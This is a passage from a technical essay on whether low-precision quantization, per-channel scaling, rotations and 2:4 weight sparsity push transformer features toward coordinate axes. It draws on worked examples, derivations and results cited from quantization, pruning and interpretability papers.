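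*s*ⱼ = max|*X*ⱼ|^α / max|*W*ⱼ|^(1−α)

from the activations on some sample texts, usually with α = 0.5. The largest activation and the largest weight in channel *j* then both become √(max|*X*ⱼ| · max|*W*ⱼ|), as *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) points out.

Suppose two tokens have activations (64, 1) and (64, −1), and one output has weights (1, 1). The exact outputs are 65 and 63. Now suppose the hardware uses 4-bit integers from −7 to 7, with one scale per token and one for the weights. The gap between neighbouring representable activation values is 64/7, or about 9.1, so the second entry of each token rounds to zero and both outputs are 64.

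The formula with α = 0.5 gives *s* = (8, 1). The tokens become (8, 1) and (8, −1), and the weights become (8, 1). The gap is now 8/7, so the small entries round to about 1.14 or −1.14 instead of zero. The outputs are 64 + 1.31 = 65.3 and 64 − 1.31 = 62.7.

Moving the whole outlier into the weights, with *s* = (64, 1), would fail the same way as doing nothing. The activations would become (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the first weight would become 64, and the second would round to zero beside it.

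| Treatment before rounding | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| None, exact arithmetic | 65 | 63 |
| None | 64 | 64 |
| Migration with *s* = (8, 1) | 65.3 | 62.7 |
| Migration with *s* = (64, 1) | 64 | 64 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 65 | 65 |
| A separate scale for each activation channel | 65 | 63 |

The last row shows the ideal case, which the hardware doesn't allow, where the two channels have scales of 64/7 and 1/7 and every entry is exact.

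### What per-channel scales absorb

Per-channel scales make rounding indifferent to the size of each channel. If we multiply every value in channel *j* by 10, its largest magnitude also grows tenfold, and so does its scale. Dividing one by the other gives the same integers as before. For any diagonal matrix *D* with no zeros on the diagonal, a symmetric quantizer *Q* with per-channel scales therefore satisfies

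*Q*(*XD*) = *Q*(*X*)*D*

Reordering the channels is also harmless, because each scale moves with its channel.

By contrast, mixing the channels before rounding can erase the difference between tokens. In the example, rotating the tokens by 45 degrees gives roughly (45.96, 44.55) and (44.55, 45.96). Both channels now have the same scale, and at 4 bits all four entries round to 45.96, so the two tokens become identical. They would have stayed distinct if they had been rounded before the rotation. The only rotations that also fit the form "stretch, flip and reorder" are reorderings and sign flips, the same ones that a quantizer with a single scale allows. Per-channel scales therefore remove the effect of channel size, but the axes are no less special algebraically.

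The residual stream has almost the opposite symmetry. A transformer with equal RMSNorm gains can compute the same function after any rotation of its stream, but stretching one coordinate changes RMSNorm's denominator and therefore the normalized size of every other coordinate. *Dense Structural Compression of Transformers via Gauge-Correct Channel Removal* (2026) notes that, for this reason, channels cannot be freely rescaled under standard RMSNorm. SmoothQuant avoids this problem by rescaling channels after normalization.

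### Scaling compared with rotation

Rotation did badly in the example because there were only two channels. Spreading a lone outlier over *d* channels reduces its size by at most a factor of √*d*, which is about 1.4 for two channels and 64 for 4,096. Migration can shrink an outlier by any factor, but the weights that multiply it must grow by the same factor.

In *ParoQuant*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately and together on LLaMA-3-8B. They rounded the weights to 4-bit integers in groups of 128 and left the activations in 16 bits. They restricted the rotations to eight rounds, each turning up to 64 separate pairs of channels within a group. The table gives perplexity on web text, where the 16-bit model scored 7.10.

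| Change before rounding | Perplexity | Perplexity after fine-tuning the weights and step sizes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.56 | 7.42 |
| Per-channel scaling | 7.40 | 7.41 |
| Pairwise rotations | 7.50 | 7.40 |
| Both | 7.35 | 7.27 |

Before fine-tuning, the gain from combining scaling and rotation is nearly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they correct different errors. Scaling evens out the average size of whole channels, while a rotation can combine a large entry with a small one. The test favours scaling somewhat, because the rotations were limited and the activations stayed in 16 bits. When Liang and colleagues optimized transforms for a single weight matrix, rotations reduced its output error more than scaling did.

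Rotation has a clearer advantage when both weights and activations have 4 bits. *Localizing and Fixing the Instability of Hadamard Rotations on 4-bit Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that SmoothQuant scaling scored 4.4 to 22.8 percentage points lower than a Hadamard rotation within groups of channels on seven vision transformers. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* found that scaling usually made activations flatter than rotation did but also made the weights much harder to round, which is a likely reason for the gap.

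Methods that combine rotation with per-channel scaling can apply them in either order, and the order determines which channels' sizes the scales record. *Trainable Smooth-Rotation Transforms with Learned Channel Scales for LLM Quantization* (2026) scales first, so its scales record the sizes of the model's native channels. Liu and colleagues, in CodeQuant2, rotate first, so their scales record the sizes of mixtures of those channels. With a fixed random rotation and SmoothQuant scales, their model averaged 66.4% accuracy on six reasoning and coding tasks. Fine-tuning both transforms raised the average to 70.4%, but they did not test either transform alone.

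### Scales computed after training

A scale computed after training can't have shaped the network's features. It can only record, sometimes poorly, how large each channel became. *Rotated Runtime Smooth* (2024) points out that SmoothQuant's scales depend on the sample texts, which may not match the text a model later processes. If one token has an unusually large value in a channel, the resulting scale also shrinks that channel's ordinary values so much that rounding can erase them.

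Scaling also helps less when a model has few outliers to record. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* tested SmoothQuant on 24.6-billion-parameter models with FP4 weights and activations. SmoothQuant raised average accuracy by 0.34 points in a standard model with an outlier channel and by 0.13 points in a model with learned gates that kept its activations small. Both gains are small, so the comparison is only suggestive.

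The key cache is a clearer practical case. While generating text, a transformer stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. The dot product of the new token's query vector with each key determines how much attention the key's token gets. The cache grows with the length of the text, so engineers often round its numbers to a few bits each.

Keys have outliers in a few fixed channels, while the outliers in values are less extreme. *KVQuant* (2024) responded by giving each key channel its own scale. This avoids the hardware limit if the queries stay in higher precision. When *c*ⱼ is the scale of key channel *j* and *K*ⱼ is a key's integer in that channel,

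Σ *q*ⱼ (*c*ⱼ *K*ⱼ) = Σ (*q*ⱼ *c*ⱼ) *K*ⱼ

so software can multiply the query by the scales once and use the integers directly, much as SmoothQuant moves scales into the weights. It can also convert the keys back to 16 bits before multiplying.

New tokens keep arriving, which complicates the choice of scale. According to *OScaR* (2026), a method called KIVI introduced the solution of keeping the newest keys in full precision until they fill a block, then computing one scale per channel for that block. Values get one scale per token. In a simulated test of retrieving lines from a text, *No Token Left Behind* (2024) found 99.2% accuracy with per-channel key scales and 92.6% with per-token scales, even with a correction that balanced the channels. Both caches were a third of their original size.

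These scales work because the outlier channels are consistent. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) found that keys within an outlier channel have fairly uniform values, except at a few tokens, where the values are very small. These tokens widen the range the scale must cover, so the method stores them in full precision.

The trained weights appear to create the outlier channels in the keys before any scale exists. *XQuant* (2025) splits the matrix that produces the keys into factors by singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that the matrix stretches most and least. After the first factor was applied, all the outliers lay in a single channel, in every layer of several models. The paper suggests that the remaining factors spread this channel over the keys, which would produce the outlier channels that the scales later record.

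Engineers can also deal with the same outliers without per-channel scales. Du, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *BitDecoding-FP4*, multiply queries and keys directly in FP4. FP4's block scales rule out a separate scale for each key channel, so Du and colleagues instead subtract each channel's average, μ, from every key. Since

*q* · (*k* − μ) = *q* · *k* − *q* · μ

this lowers every token's score by the same amount, which softmax ignores. A Hadamard rotation then spreads the remaining outliers. With more precise queries and better scaling of the attention weights, the method stayed within 0.5 points of a 16-bit cache on average, while an existing NVFP4 cache lost 8.5 points on Qwen3-4B. The model itself was the same in both cases, with the same outlier channels.

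### Scales recomputed at each training step

In low-precision training, software recomputes most scales from the current values at every step. Changing a scale changes the rounding error but not the value being rounded, so the scale can affect learning only through that error.

That influence does little to make channels grow, because doubling a channel's size also doubles its scale and leaves its relative error the same. Per-channel scales also remove any pressure that a shared scale puts on the network to avoid outliers. In a matrix that writes to the residual stream, for example, large weights for one stream coordinate don't make the weights for other coordinates any coarser. They do increase the absolute error in their own coordinate, so basis-dependent noise remains. The FP8 and FP4 experiments compared whole training recipes, so they can't separate this effect from others.

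### Learned gains

The per-channel gains in a normalization layer have a more direct route to the features. If *x*ⱼ is coordinate *j* after division by the root-mean-square and γⱼ is its gain, the layer's output is *y*ⱼ = γⱼ*x*ⱼ. The gradient for the gain is

∂*L*/∂γⱼ = Σ (∂*L*/∂*y*ⱼ) · *x*ⱼ, summed over tokens

The effect of a gain on coordinate *j* depends on the signal in that coordinate as well as on rounding error. A single gain also rescales the input to every weight applied to coordinate *j*. Unequal gains can therefore change the direction of a feature as the next layer receives it. For example, doubling the first coordinate of a feature along (1, 1) moves it from 45 degrees to about 27 degrees from the first axis.

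*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* found that gains and outliers worked together in a 24.6-billion-parameter model. Most gains were close to 1, but in channel 304, which held the outlier, they fell as low as 0.004. The outlier shrank the other coordinates during normalization, and its tiny gain then almost removed it from the next layer's input. A gain can remove an outlier this way only if the outlier lies on an axis. That may favour keeping outliers there, although the next matrix could also learn to ignore a large component in any other direction.

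The same paper tested a learned scale by adding a vector λ of per-channel multipliers before normalization, so the layer computed RMSNorm(λ ⊙ *x*). In a 2-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640 and the loss improved slightly. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the persistent outlier channel disappeared. One entry of λ reached 7.19, and the gain for that channel fell to 0.06. The extra vector had replaced part of the outlier's function, so a learned scale can change how large a stream coordinate grows. This result concerns only a few extreme coordinates, not the directions of ordinary features.

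Studies disagree about whether gains generally enlarge outliers. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, found that the learned rescaling inside normalization layers created additional outlier channels. Ahmadian and colleagues also regard gains as amplifiers of outliers, because the FP16 models with larger rounding errors had more widely spread gains. But BLOOM tolerates 8-bit rounding fairly well, even though its gains had about five times the spread of those in Ahmadian and colleagues' best 6-billion-parameter model.

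Gains can't be the only source of large activations. Ahmadian and colleagues found that every gain in OPT-6B was exactly 1, yet in one layer its 8-bit error was 27.7 times that of their own model. They could not find out why the gains were equal. If the developers folded learned gains into the weights before releasing the model, the gains could still have influenced its training. The controlled experiments by He and colleagues are stronger evidence because outliers formed even without learned gains.

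Per-channel gains also seem to contribute little to accuracy. *Transformers without Tears* (2019) compared RMSNorm with a version that has a single gain per layer, and the single gain gave the same or better translation quality. Developers could therefore remove this source of coordinate preference with little loss of accuracy, at least in models of that kind.

### Learned step sizes

Quantization-aware training includes rounding in the forward pass so that a model can adapt to it. Some methods also learn the step size *s*, the gap between neighbouring values, instead of computing it from the largest entry. With the straight-through estimator, the derivative of a rounded value is

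∂/∂*s* [*s* · round(*x*/*s*)] = round(*x*/*s*) − *x*/*s*

for values within the format's range. The right side is the rounding error measured in steps, so it is never larger than a half. A value outside the range contributes more, because its derivative is the largest integer the format can store, with the value's sign. A learned step size thus responds to rounding and clipping errors, while a normalization gain responds to the whole signal.

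Experiments suggest that many weight updates in this kind of training correct scattered errors. In *ResQAdam*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested optimizers that keep only the strongest few directions of each weight matrix's gradient. With 2-bit weights, these did clearly worse than the full Adam-type optimizer. Adding back only the signs of the discarded part recovered most of the lost quality. Ma and colleagues propose that training has to compensate for errors in individual weights, and that these errors don't line up along a few directions. Such corrections could leave the main features' directions unchanged, but Ma and colleagues measured perplexity and accuracy, not these directions.

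Some fine-tuning methods freeze the integers and train only the scales. The derivative of a weight with respect to its scale is the integer, so the scale acts as a gain. If a matrix that writes to the residual stream has one scale per output channel, training the scales can stretch the matrix's output along the stream's axes but can't mix the coordinates. This can tilt a feature spread over several coordinates towards one of them, but it can't move a feature off an axis it already lies on.

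## Does 2:4 weight sparsity tie features to coordinates?

Rounding and per-channel scales affect how accurately a network represents its weights and activations, whereas a zero weight disconnects an output from one coordinate of its input. Under the 2:4 rule, every output loses at least half of its connections. Each output can keep a different half, however, so this loss may not be a strong reason for a network to align its features with the coordinates.

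### The pattern and the hardware

Let *W* be a weight matrix with one row per output and one column per input coordinate. The 2:4 rule divides each row into groups of four consecutive weights and allows at most two nonzero weights in each group. Each group has six possible masks, one for each choice of the two positions that may be nonzero.

Chips can exploit this pattern because it is regular. Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026), in *SpenseGPT*, explain that a compressed matrix needs only the surviving weights and a few bits per group to record their positions. The chip therefore loads less data and does fewer multiplications. NVIDIA, AMD and Meta all make hardware that supports the pattern. On a recent NVIDIA chip, only large batches of tokens came close to the full twofold speedup. Small batches gained little and sometimes ran more slowly than with ordinary matrices.

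### Rotating a 2:4 matrix

A 2:4 row can pick out a single coordinate exactly, with weights such as (1, 0, 0, 0), but it can't compute the average of all four coordinates in a group, because that needs four equal weights. A rotation can turn one of these directions into the other, so the functions that a 2:4 matrix can compute depend on the choice of axes.

The same problem arises when we rotate a transformer's residual stream. Each matrix that reads from the stream changes from *W* to *WR*ᵀ. Suppose a group of weights is (3, 0, 4, 0) and *R* turns the first two axes by 45 degrees. The group becomes roughly (2.12, 2.12, 4, 0), which has three nonzero weights instead of the two allowed. Matrices that write to the stream change from *W* to *RW*, so their new rows are mixtures of the old ones. If one row has nonzero weights in the first two positions of a group and another has them in the last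 two, their mixture usually has four. The rotated network computes the same function, but it generally breaks the 2:4 rule.

Only a few rotations of the input preserve the pattern for every 2:4 matrix. The allowed rows form a collection of subspaces, one for each combination of masks. The coordinate axes are the only lines we can get by intersecting these subspaces, so a rotation that preserves the collection must map axes to axes. It must also keep the coordinates in each group of four together. The remaining options are reordering coordinates within a group, swapping whole groups and flipping signs. A block-scaled format with blocks of four has the same symmetries.

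Rescaling a coordinate also preserves the pattern, because a zero weight stays zero when multiplied by any number. But rescaling before pruning can change which weights the pruning method removes. For example, folding a normalization layer's gains into the next matrix may change which weights are the smallest in their groups.

### Why the constraint is mild

The rule groups the coordinates but gives none of them priority over another. Each row has its own mask, so a coordinate pruned for one output can still contribute to the next. If all rows shared one mask, the layer would lose half of its input coordinates, and any feature lying on one of those would disappear. With separate masks, a layer with thousands of outputs can still use every coordinate in many of them.

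For matrices that write to the residual stream, the grouping doesn't involve the stream's coordinates. Each row corresponds to one of those coordinates, and each group lies within a single row, spanning columns that correspond to MLP neurons or attention channels. We can therefore reorder the rows without breaking the pattern.

Neurons inside an MLP are also easy to regroup. Lee and colleagues reorder them by rearranging the rows of the matrices that feed the neurons and the columns of the matrix that takes their outputs, which leaves the MLP's output unchanged. Their method leaves some neurons' weights unpruned and places these neurons next to each other so that the chip can process them as one ordinary matrix. With the same number of unpruned neurons, the score on a set of competition maths problems could fall from 76.67 to 8.89 when different neurons were chosen. These differences in importance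 between neurons come from training, since the 2:4 rule treats all neurons alike.

Large activations can introduce a ranking that the rule itself doesn't contain. Wanda, a common pruning method, scores each weight by its magnitude times the size of the input it multiplies:

score = |*W*ᵢⱼ| · ‖*X*ⱼ‖

where *X*ⱼ holds the values of input coordinate *j* over some sample texts. Suppose one coordinate in a group has inputs 20 times larger than its three neighbours, and the weights are Gaussian. Wanda then keeps that coordinate's weight in about 97% of rows. Its neighbours have to share the remaining place, so each survives in about a third of rows instead of half. An outlier channel therefore harms its neighbours under 2:4 pruning much as it does in a block-scaled format, by taking up a resource that the group shares.

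### How much of a direction survives

In *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit*, Koyuncu (2026) analyzes how much the pattern distorts a random unit vector, which represents a row that wasn't designed for it. Pruning keeps the two entries with the largest magnitudes in each group of four and sets the others to zero. As the number of entries grows, the cosine similarity between the original vector and the pruned copy approaches a constant. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors have the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

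| Pattern | Share of squared length kept | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 0.818 | 0.905 | 25° |
| 2:4 | 0.868 | 0.931 | 21° |
| 4:8 | 0.897 | 0.947 | 19° |
| 8:16 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 17° |
| Largest half, no groups | 0.929 | 0.964 | 15° |

All five patterns remove half of the weights. Larger groups do less damage because they rarely force the removal of a large weight whose neighbours happen to be even larger.

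We can check the 2:4 constant by hand. The entries of a long random vector behave like independent Gaussian values. Take an entry *z*, and let *p* be the probability that another entry has a smaller magnitude. Pruning keeps *z* if at most one of the other three entries in its group is larger, which has probability

*h* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

The share of squared length that survives is the average of *z*²*h*. For a Gaussian *z*, integration by parts turns this into the average of *h* plus the average of *z* · d*h*/d*z*:

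τ = 1/2 + 2/(π√3) ≈ 0.8676

A mask that ignored the weights would keep 1/2, and choosing the largest weights adds the other term. Since pruning only deletes entries, the dot product of the original and pruned vectors is also τ. The pruned vector has length √τ, so the cosine similarity is τ/√τ = √τ ≈ 0.931. In Koyuncu's simulations with 4,096 weights, the average was 0.93142.

Keeping the largest entries brings a 2:4 row as close as possible to a typical random direction, whereas a 2:4 row can match a feature on a coordinate axis exactly. For the same length of weight vector, a 2:4 row therefore receives about 7% less signal from a feature in a random direction than from an equally strong feature on an axis. This favors aligning features with axes, but a network could compensate with slightly larger weights.

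Small errors can still add up over many layers if a network cannot adapt to them. Koyuncu pruned random networks with 512 neurons per layer and an activation function that keeps only the sign of each value. The similarity between the original and pruned networks' outputs was 0.77 after one layer, 0.32 after three and 0.04 after seven. The sign function is unusually sensitive because it turns a small change near zero into a large one. After five layers, similarity was 0.49 with the more common ReLU activation function, compared with 0.12 with the sign function.

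The constants do not depend on the axes, because a random direction is still random after a rotation. Rotating purely random weights before pruning would therefore not help on average. If rotation helps a trained model, its weights or inputs must have some structure that the random model lacks.

### Rotating before pruning

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *DenoiseRotator* that rotation helps trained models considerably. A small example shows how it can. If a matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and only one weight in each row may survive, pruning removes half of each row's squared length. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first leaves each row with a single nonzero weight of magnitude √2, so pruning removes none of its length.

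Gu and colleagues learn such rotations for each transformer layer. They give each weight an importance score, *W*ᵢⱼ² · ‖*X*ⱼ‖², and divide it by the total for its row or column to get a share *q*. The rotations are then trained to minimize the entropy

*H* = −Σ *q* log *q*

which is low when a few weights have most of the importance. A rotation leaves the total importance unchanged, so it can only move importance from some weights to others. The model's own weights stay frozen until the rotations are finished.

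The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text after pruning with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes.

| Model | Unpruned | 2:4 | 2:4 after rotation | Half, no groups | Half, no groups, after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.95 | 9.71 | 7.30 | 6.94 | 6.38 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.14 | 17.67 | 10.01 | 9.57 | 7.60 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 2.86 | 10.97 | 6.25 | 5.99 | 4.61 |
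| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.88 | 7.19 | 5.85 | 4.94 | 4.78 |

Rotation removed between 40% and 66% of the damage from 2:4 pruning in these models, so the trained axes were far from the best ones for sparsity. Finding better axes also took little training. When Gu and colleagues pruned half of LLaMA3-8B's weights without the 2:4 grouping, training the rotations for 100 steps lowered perplexity from 9.57 to 7.70, and another 1,900 steps lowered it only to 7.60.

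A learned rotation could improve on the trained axes even if they already suited sparsity better than random ones, so the improvement doesn't show that the trained axes were arbitrary. Comparing them with random rotations would test whether they were.

Part of the gain may also come from regrouping. Gu and colleagues suggest that their rotations act partly like a random reordering, which can separate important weights that fell in the same group. Reordering the inputs has no such effect when pruning ignores groups, and rotation removed a smaller share of the damage from that kind of pruning in all four models. But it still removed 57% for Mistral 7B and LLaMA3-8B, so regrouping can't be the whole explanation.

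The rotations used for low-precision formats are meant to do the opposite, spreading large values out. If training did respond to both pressures, sparsity would favour features aligned with the axes, while coarse rounding with shared scales would tend to favour features spread across them.

Rotation can also help when pruning removes whole channels. Ning and Rangaraju (2025), in *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance*, designed an activation function that splits a layer's vector into two parts and rescales both according to their lengths. Rotating either part before or after the function gives the same result, so the rotation can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. In an image classifier with this function, they rotated each part onto its principal components and deleted the weakest channels. Without retraining, the network tolerated the loss of about 70% of its parameters,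 compared with about 30% in its original axes. However, even before pruning, using this function lowered accuracy by 4.52% compared with a standard network.

### Pruning a finished model

Like a scale computed after training, a mask computed after training can't have shaped the features. It can only add error, which can greatly reduce a model's abilities, depending on the method. When Lee and colleagues applied 2:4 pruning to the MLPs of Qwen3-32B, the model's average score on four benchmarks fell from 71.7% to 60.3% with SparseGPT and to 19.0% with Wanda.

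Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, studied how pruning affects features. They pruned four language models and tested whether sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original models still worked. They removed up to 50% of the weights, without imposing the 2:4 pattern.

Their theory relates the harm to what they call perturbation energy. If pruning changes a weight matrix by Δ*W*, and Σ is the matrix of average products between pairs of input coordinates, the energy is

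ε² = tr(Δ*W* Σ Δ*W*ᵀ)

This is the average squared change in the layer's output. Removing the smallest weights ignores Σ, so it can cause large errors in directions where the inputs vary a lot. Wanda uses only the diagonal of Σ, which contains the size of each coordinate but not the correlations between coordinates, while SparseGPT uses the full matrix.

In Gemma-2-2b, the autoencoders explained 88.1% of the variance in the original activations. After pruning removed half of the model's weights, the same autoencoders explained 86.3% with Wanda, 84.7% with SparseGPT and 79.3% with simple magnitude pruning. The old feature directions therefore still described most of the activations.

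Pruning weakened interventions on single concepts more. Gupte and colleagues deleted the features associated with one concept and measured how selectively this impaired a classifier for that concept. The selectivity score fell from 0.045 to about 0.033 with Wanda or SparseGPT and to 0.013 with magnitude pruning. These results are all consistent with basis-dependent noise. The test could not have detected features moving onto the axes, because the dictionaries stayed fixed. However, pruning a finished model gives its features no chance to move in response.

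### Training under a mask

A network that trains with most of its weights at zero can adapt its features to the mask. Koyuncu's formula for pruning without groups roughly indicates how strong the pressure to adapt might be. The table shows the best cosine similarity that a long row can have with a random direction when it keeps only a given share of its weights. For a feature on an axis, the best similarity is always 1.

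| Share of weights kept | Best similarity with a random direction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 |
| 16.8% | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.66 |
| 2% | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 |

When a row keeps half of its weights, as under the 2:4 rule, a feature aligned with an axis has almost no advantage over one in a random direction. When the row keeps only one weight in 1,000, the aligned feature gives it about nine times as much signal. An output with 2,048 input coordinates has 1,024 weights under the 2:4 rule but only about two at the lowest density in the table.

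An early experiment found no effect at moderate sparsity. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from the image classifier ResNet-50. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained the network, so it could learn different features.

They then counted the units that responded to a recognizable concept, such as a texture or an object. A unit qualified if the image regions where it was most active overlapped enough with regions people had labelled with the concept. Across 2,048 units and three separately trained networks, the count stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually declined. Frankle and Bau conclude that interpretability barely suffered until more than 90% of the weights had been removed. Sparsity did not increase the number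 of interpretable units at any stage.

With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable in the original network remained interpretable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept. This stability may partly reflect the procedure, since each mask came from a trained network and training restarted from early weights of the original run. The units also follow an activation function that privileges their axes at any sparsity, so the experiment provides little evidence about coordinates that start out arbitrary, such as those of a residual stream.

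### One weight in a thousand

The results are very different at extreme sparsity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with as few as one weight in 1,000 nonzero. They started with dense matrices and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every optimizer step, gradually reducing the number they kept. The embeddings were sparse too, so every route into the residual stream had few connections.

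For each of 20 simple coding tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the network that could still perform the task, which they call a circuit. When the sparse and dense models had the same loss on ordinary text, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

Some concepts occupied single channels of the residual stream. In a circuit that closes nested lists, one attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and writes the result to channel 1249, where the size of the value represents how deeply the list is nested. Because the head takes an average, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly, and their test confirmed this. A second head reads the depth and writes to channel 1079, where a positive value means that the model should close a nested list.

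A neuron with only a few connections can't read a concept that is spread over hundreds of channels, so training favours concepts that occupy one channel or a few. The alignment was still incomplete. The open-bracket signal came from three channels, and in more complex tasks concepts were often spread over several components that also had other functions.

Two other parts of the training could have contributed to the alignment. Gao and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam, and Adam favours the coordinate axes. But dense transformers are usually trained with Adam too, and they don't have circuits this compact. In the sparse models, only about one in four activations could be nonzero wherever a layer read from the stream, wrote to it or computed internally. This constraint acts entry by entry, so it could privilege the axes even if the weights were dense.

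Some evidence suggests that weight sparsity had a separate effect. The kurtosis of the residual stream rose as the weights became sparser. Models with sparser weights could also keep more activations nonzero before individual entries began to mix unrelated concepts. A few outlier channels can raise kurtosis on their own, so the individual circuits are better evidence that ordinary features had moved onto coordinates.

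Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They sampled weights from the MLP layers, set each one to zero in turn, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules describing when each weight mattered, such as after a quotation mark. For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo little. The rule also had to work on text that the language model hadn't seen.

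| Model | Share of weights at zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture and training text | none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | none | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, and the sparse one had about six times the dense one's rate. An MLP weight connects one coordinate of the stream to one neuron. If the coordinate mixed many unrelated features, a short rule would rarely predict when the weight mattered. So the higher rate suggests that coordinates in the sparse model had more specific meanings, though most of its nonzero weights still had no reliable rule.

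Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so training at such low density does not save computing power. Practical hardware formats stay close to 50% density, where the pressure on features to align with coordinates is far weaker.

### The range near 50%

Two of these studies cover this range, but neither used the 2:4 pattern. Frankle and Bau's third round of pruning left 51% of the weights and did not visibly change the number of interpretable units. Gupte and colleagues tested 50% sparsity in language models, but imposed it only after training. A direct test would train two transformers from the same initial weights, one with 2:4 matrices throughout and one without, and compare how closely their features align with the residual stream's axes.

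The grouping would provide another useful check. A coordinate that most outputs depend on takes up one of the two nonzero weights allowed in its group almost everywhere, so a network that adapts to the 2:4 rule should spread its important coordinates over different groups, whereas under block scales we would expect outliers to cluster. If 200 important coordinates were placed at random in a stream of 2,048, about 29 pairs would share a group. A much smaller number would suggest that the 2:4 rule had influenced which coordinates became important, because Adam alone shouldn't make such pairs rarer.

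## When is coordinatewise coarseness strong enough to shape features?

Sparsity pushes features toward the axes only weakly when half of a matrix's weights are kept, but strongly when one in 1,000 is kept. Rounding covers a similar range, from tens of thousands of possible values per coordinate in BF16 to 15 in FP4 and fewer in some experimental networks. Its effect on features depends on how much the rounding error raises the training loss, and on whether the error distorts features on the axes more or less than features elsewhere.

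### How noise becomes a preference

Rounding an activation vector *x* adds a small error. If the errors average to zero, they change the expected loss, to second order, by ½ tr(*HC*), where *C* is the covariance of the errors and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to *x*. The same penalty arises in FP4 training. Training reduces the expected loss, so it favours networks in which this penalty is small.

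If the rounding error has the same variance *s*² in every direction, the second-order penalty on the expected loss is ½ *s*² tr(*H*), where *H* is the Hessian of the loss. A rotation turns *H* into *RHR*ᵀ, which has the same trace. An evenly spaced grid with a fixed, fine step therefore favours flat regions of the loss but, to this order, does not favour any particular axes.

Floating-point error has variance *c* · *xᵢ*² in coordinate *i*, where *c* is the square of the format's typical relative error. The penalty becomes

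½ *c* Σ *Hᵢᵢxᵢ*²

which does depend on the axes, because it pairs the size of each coordinate with the curvature along it.

Dropout adds noise of the same form. It sets a random share *p* of the entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − *p*, which gives each entry a variance of *xᵢ*² · *p*/(1 − *p*). So we can express each format's *c* as an equivalent dropout rate.

| Format | *c* | Dropout rate with the same variance |
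|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0003% |
| FP8 E4M3 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.07% |
| FP4 E2M1 | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 1.1% |

By this measure even FP4 is mild compared with dropout, which engineers often use at rates of 10% or more. But the FP4 figure is too low for many entries, because those far below the largest in their block have much bigger relative errors.

*ASNI* (2019), a paper on adding structured noise to networks, derives a similar penalty for a linear layer trained with squared error. With ordinary dropout, only the variance of each unit enters the penalty. In a deep network, a layer's inputs also depend on trained weights, so the noise might change the representation, but *ASNI* presents this only as a hint that needs more careful analysis.

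### What floating-point noise favours

The penalty depends on the axes, but it does not necessarily pull features onto them. Suppose the next layer must read two features of strengths *A* and *a*, and the loss is the sum of the squared relative errors of the two readings. If the features lie on separate axes, each reading has a relative error variance of *c*, for a total of 2*c*.

Now spread both features evenly over *d* coordinates, in perpendicular directions whose entries are all ±1/√*d*. Each reading averages the errors of all the coordinates, so its error variance is *c*(*A*² + *a*²)/*d*. With *r* = *A*/*a*, the two relative variances add up to

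*c* (*r*² + 2 + 1/*r*²) / *d*

For features of equal strength this is 4*c*/*d*, far less than 2*c*. Separate axes become better only when *r*² exceeds about 2*d*. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, one feature would have to be about 50 times stronger than the other. Floating-point noise therefore somewhat favors giving extreme outliers their own axes, but for ordinary features it favors directions that are not aligned with the axes.

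With the straight-through estimator, this pressure does not reach the weights that produce *x*, but the penalty does affect the weights *w* applied to *x*. For a squared-error loss, the penalty is ½ *c* Σ *wᵢ*²*xᵢ*², which acts like weight decay that is stronger on larger coordinates. A network can reduce it by relying less on its large coordinates, without moving any feature.

### The fourth-order term

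Evenly spaced rounding has a preference of its own, but only in a much smaller term. If the error is uniform between −*D*/2 and *D*/2, its fourth moment is *D*⁴/80. A Gaussian with the same variance would have a fourth moment of 3(*D*²/12)² = *D*⁴/48. The difference is the fourth cumulant:

*D*⁴/80 − *D*⁴/48 = −*D*⁴/120

Dividing the fourth cumulant of uniform noise by the squared variance gives an excess kurtosis of −1.2, so the noise has lighter tails than a Gaussian. In two dimensions it fills a square, so its shape depends on the axes even though its covariance does not.

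The third-order term of the expansion vanishes because the errors are symmetric. If they are also independent, the fourth-order term is

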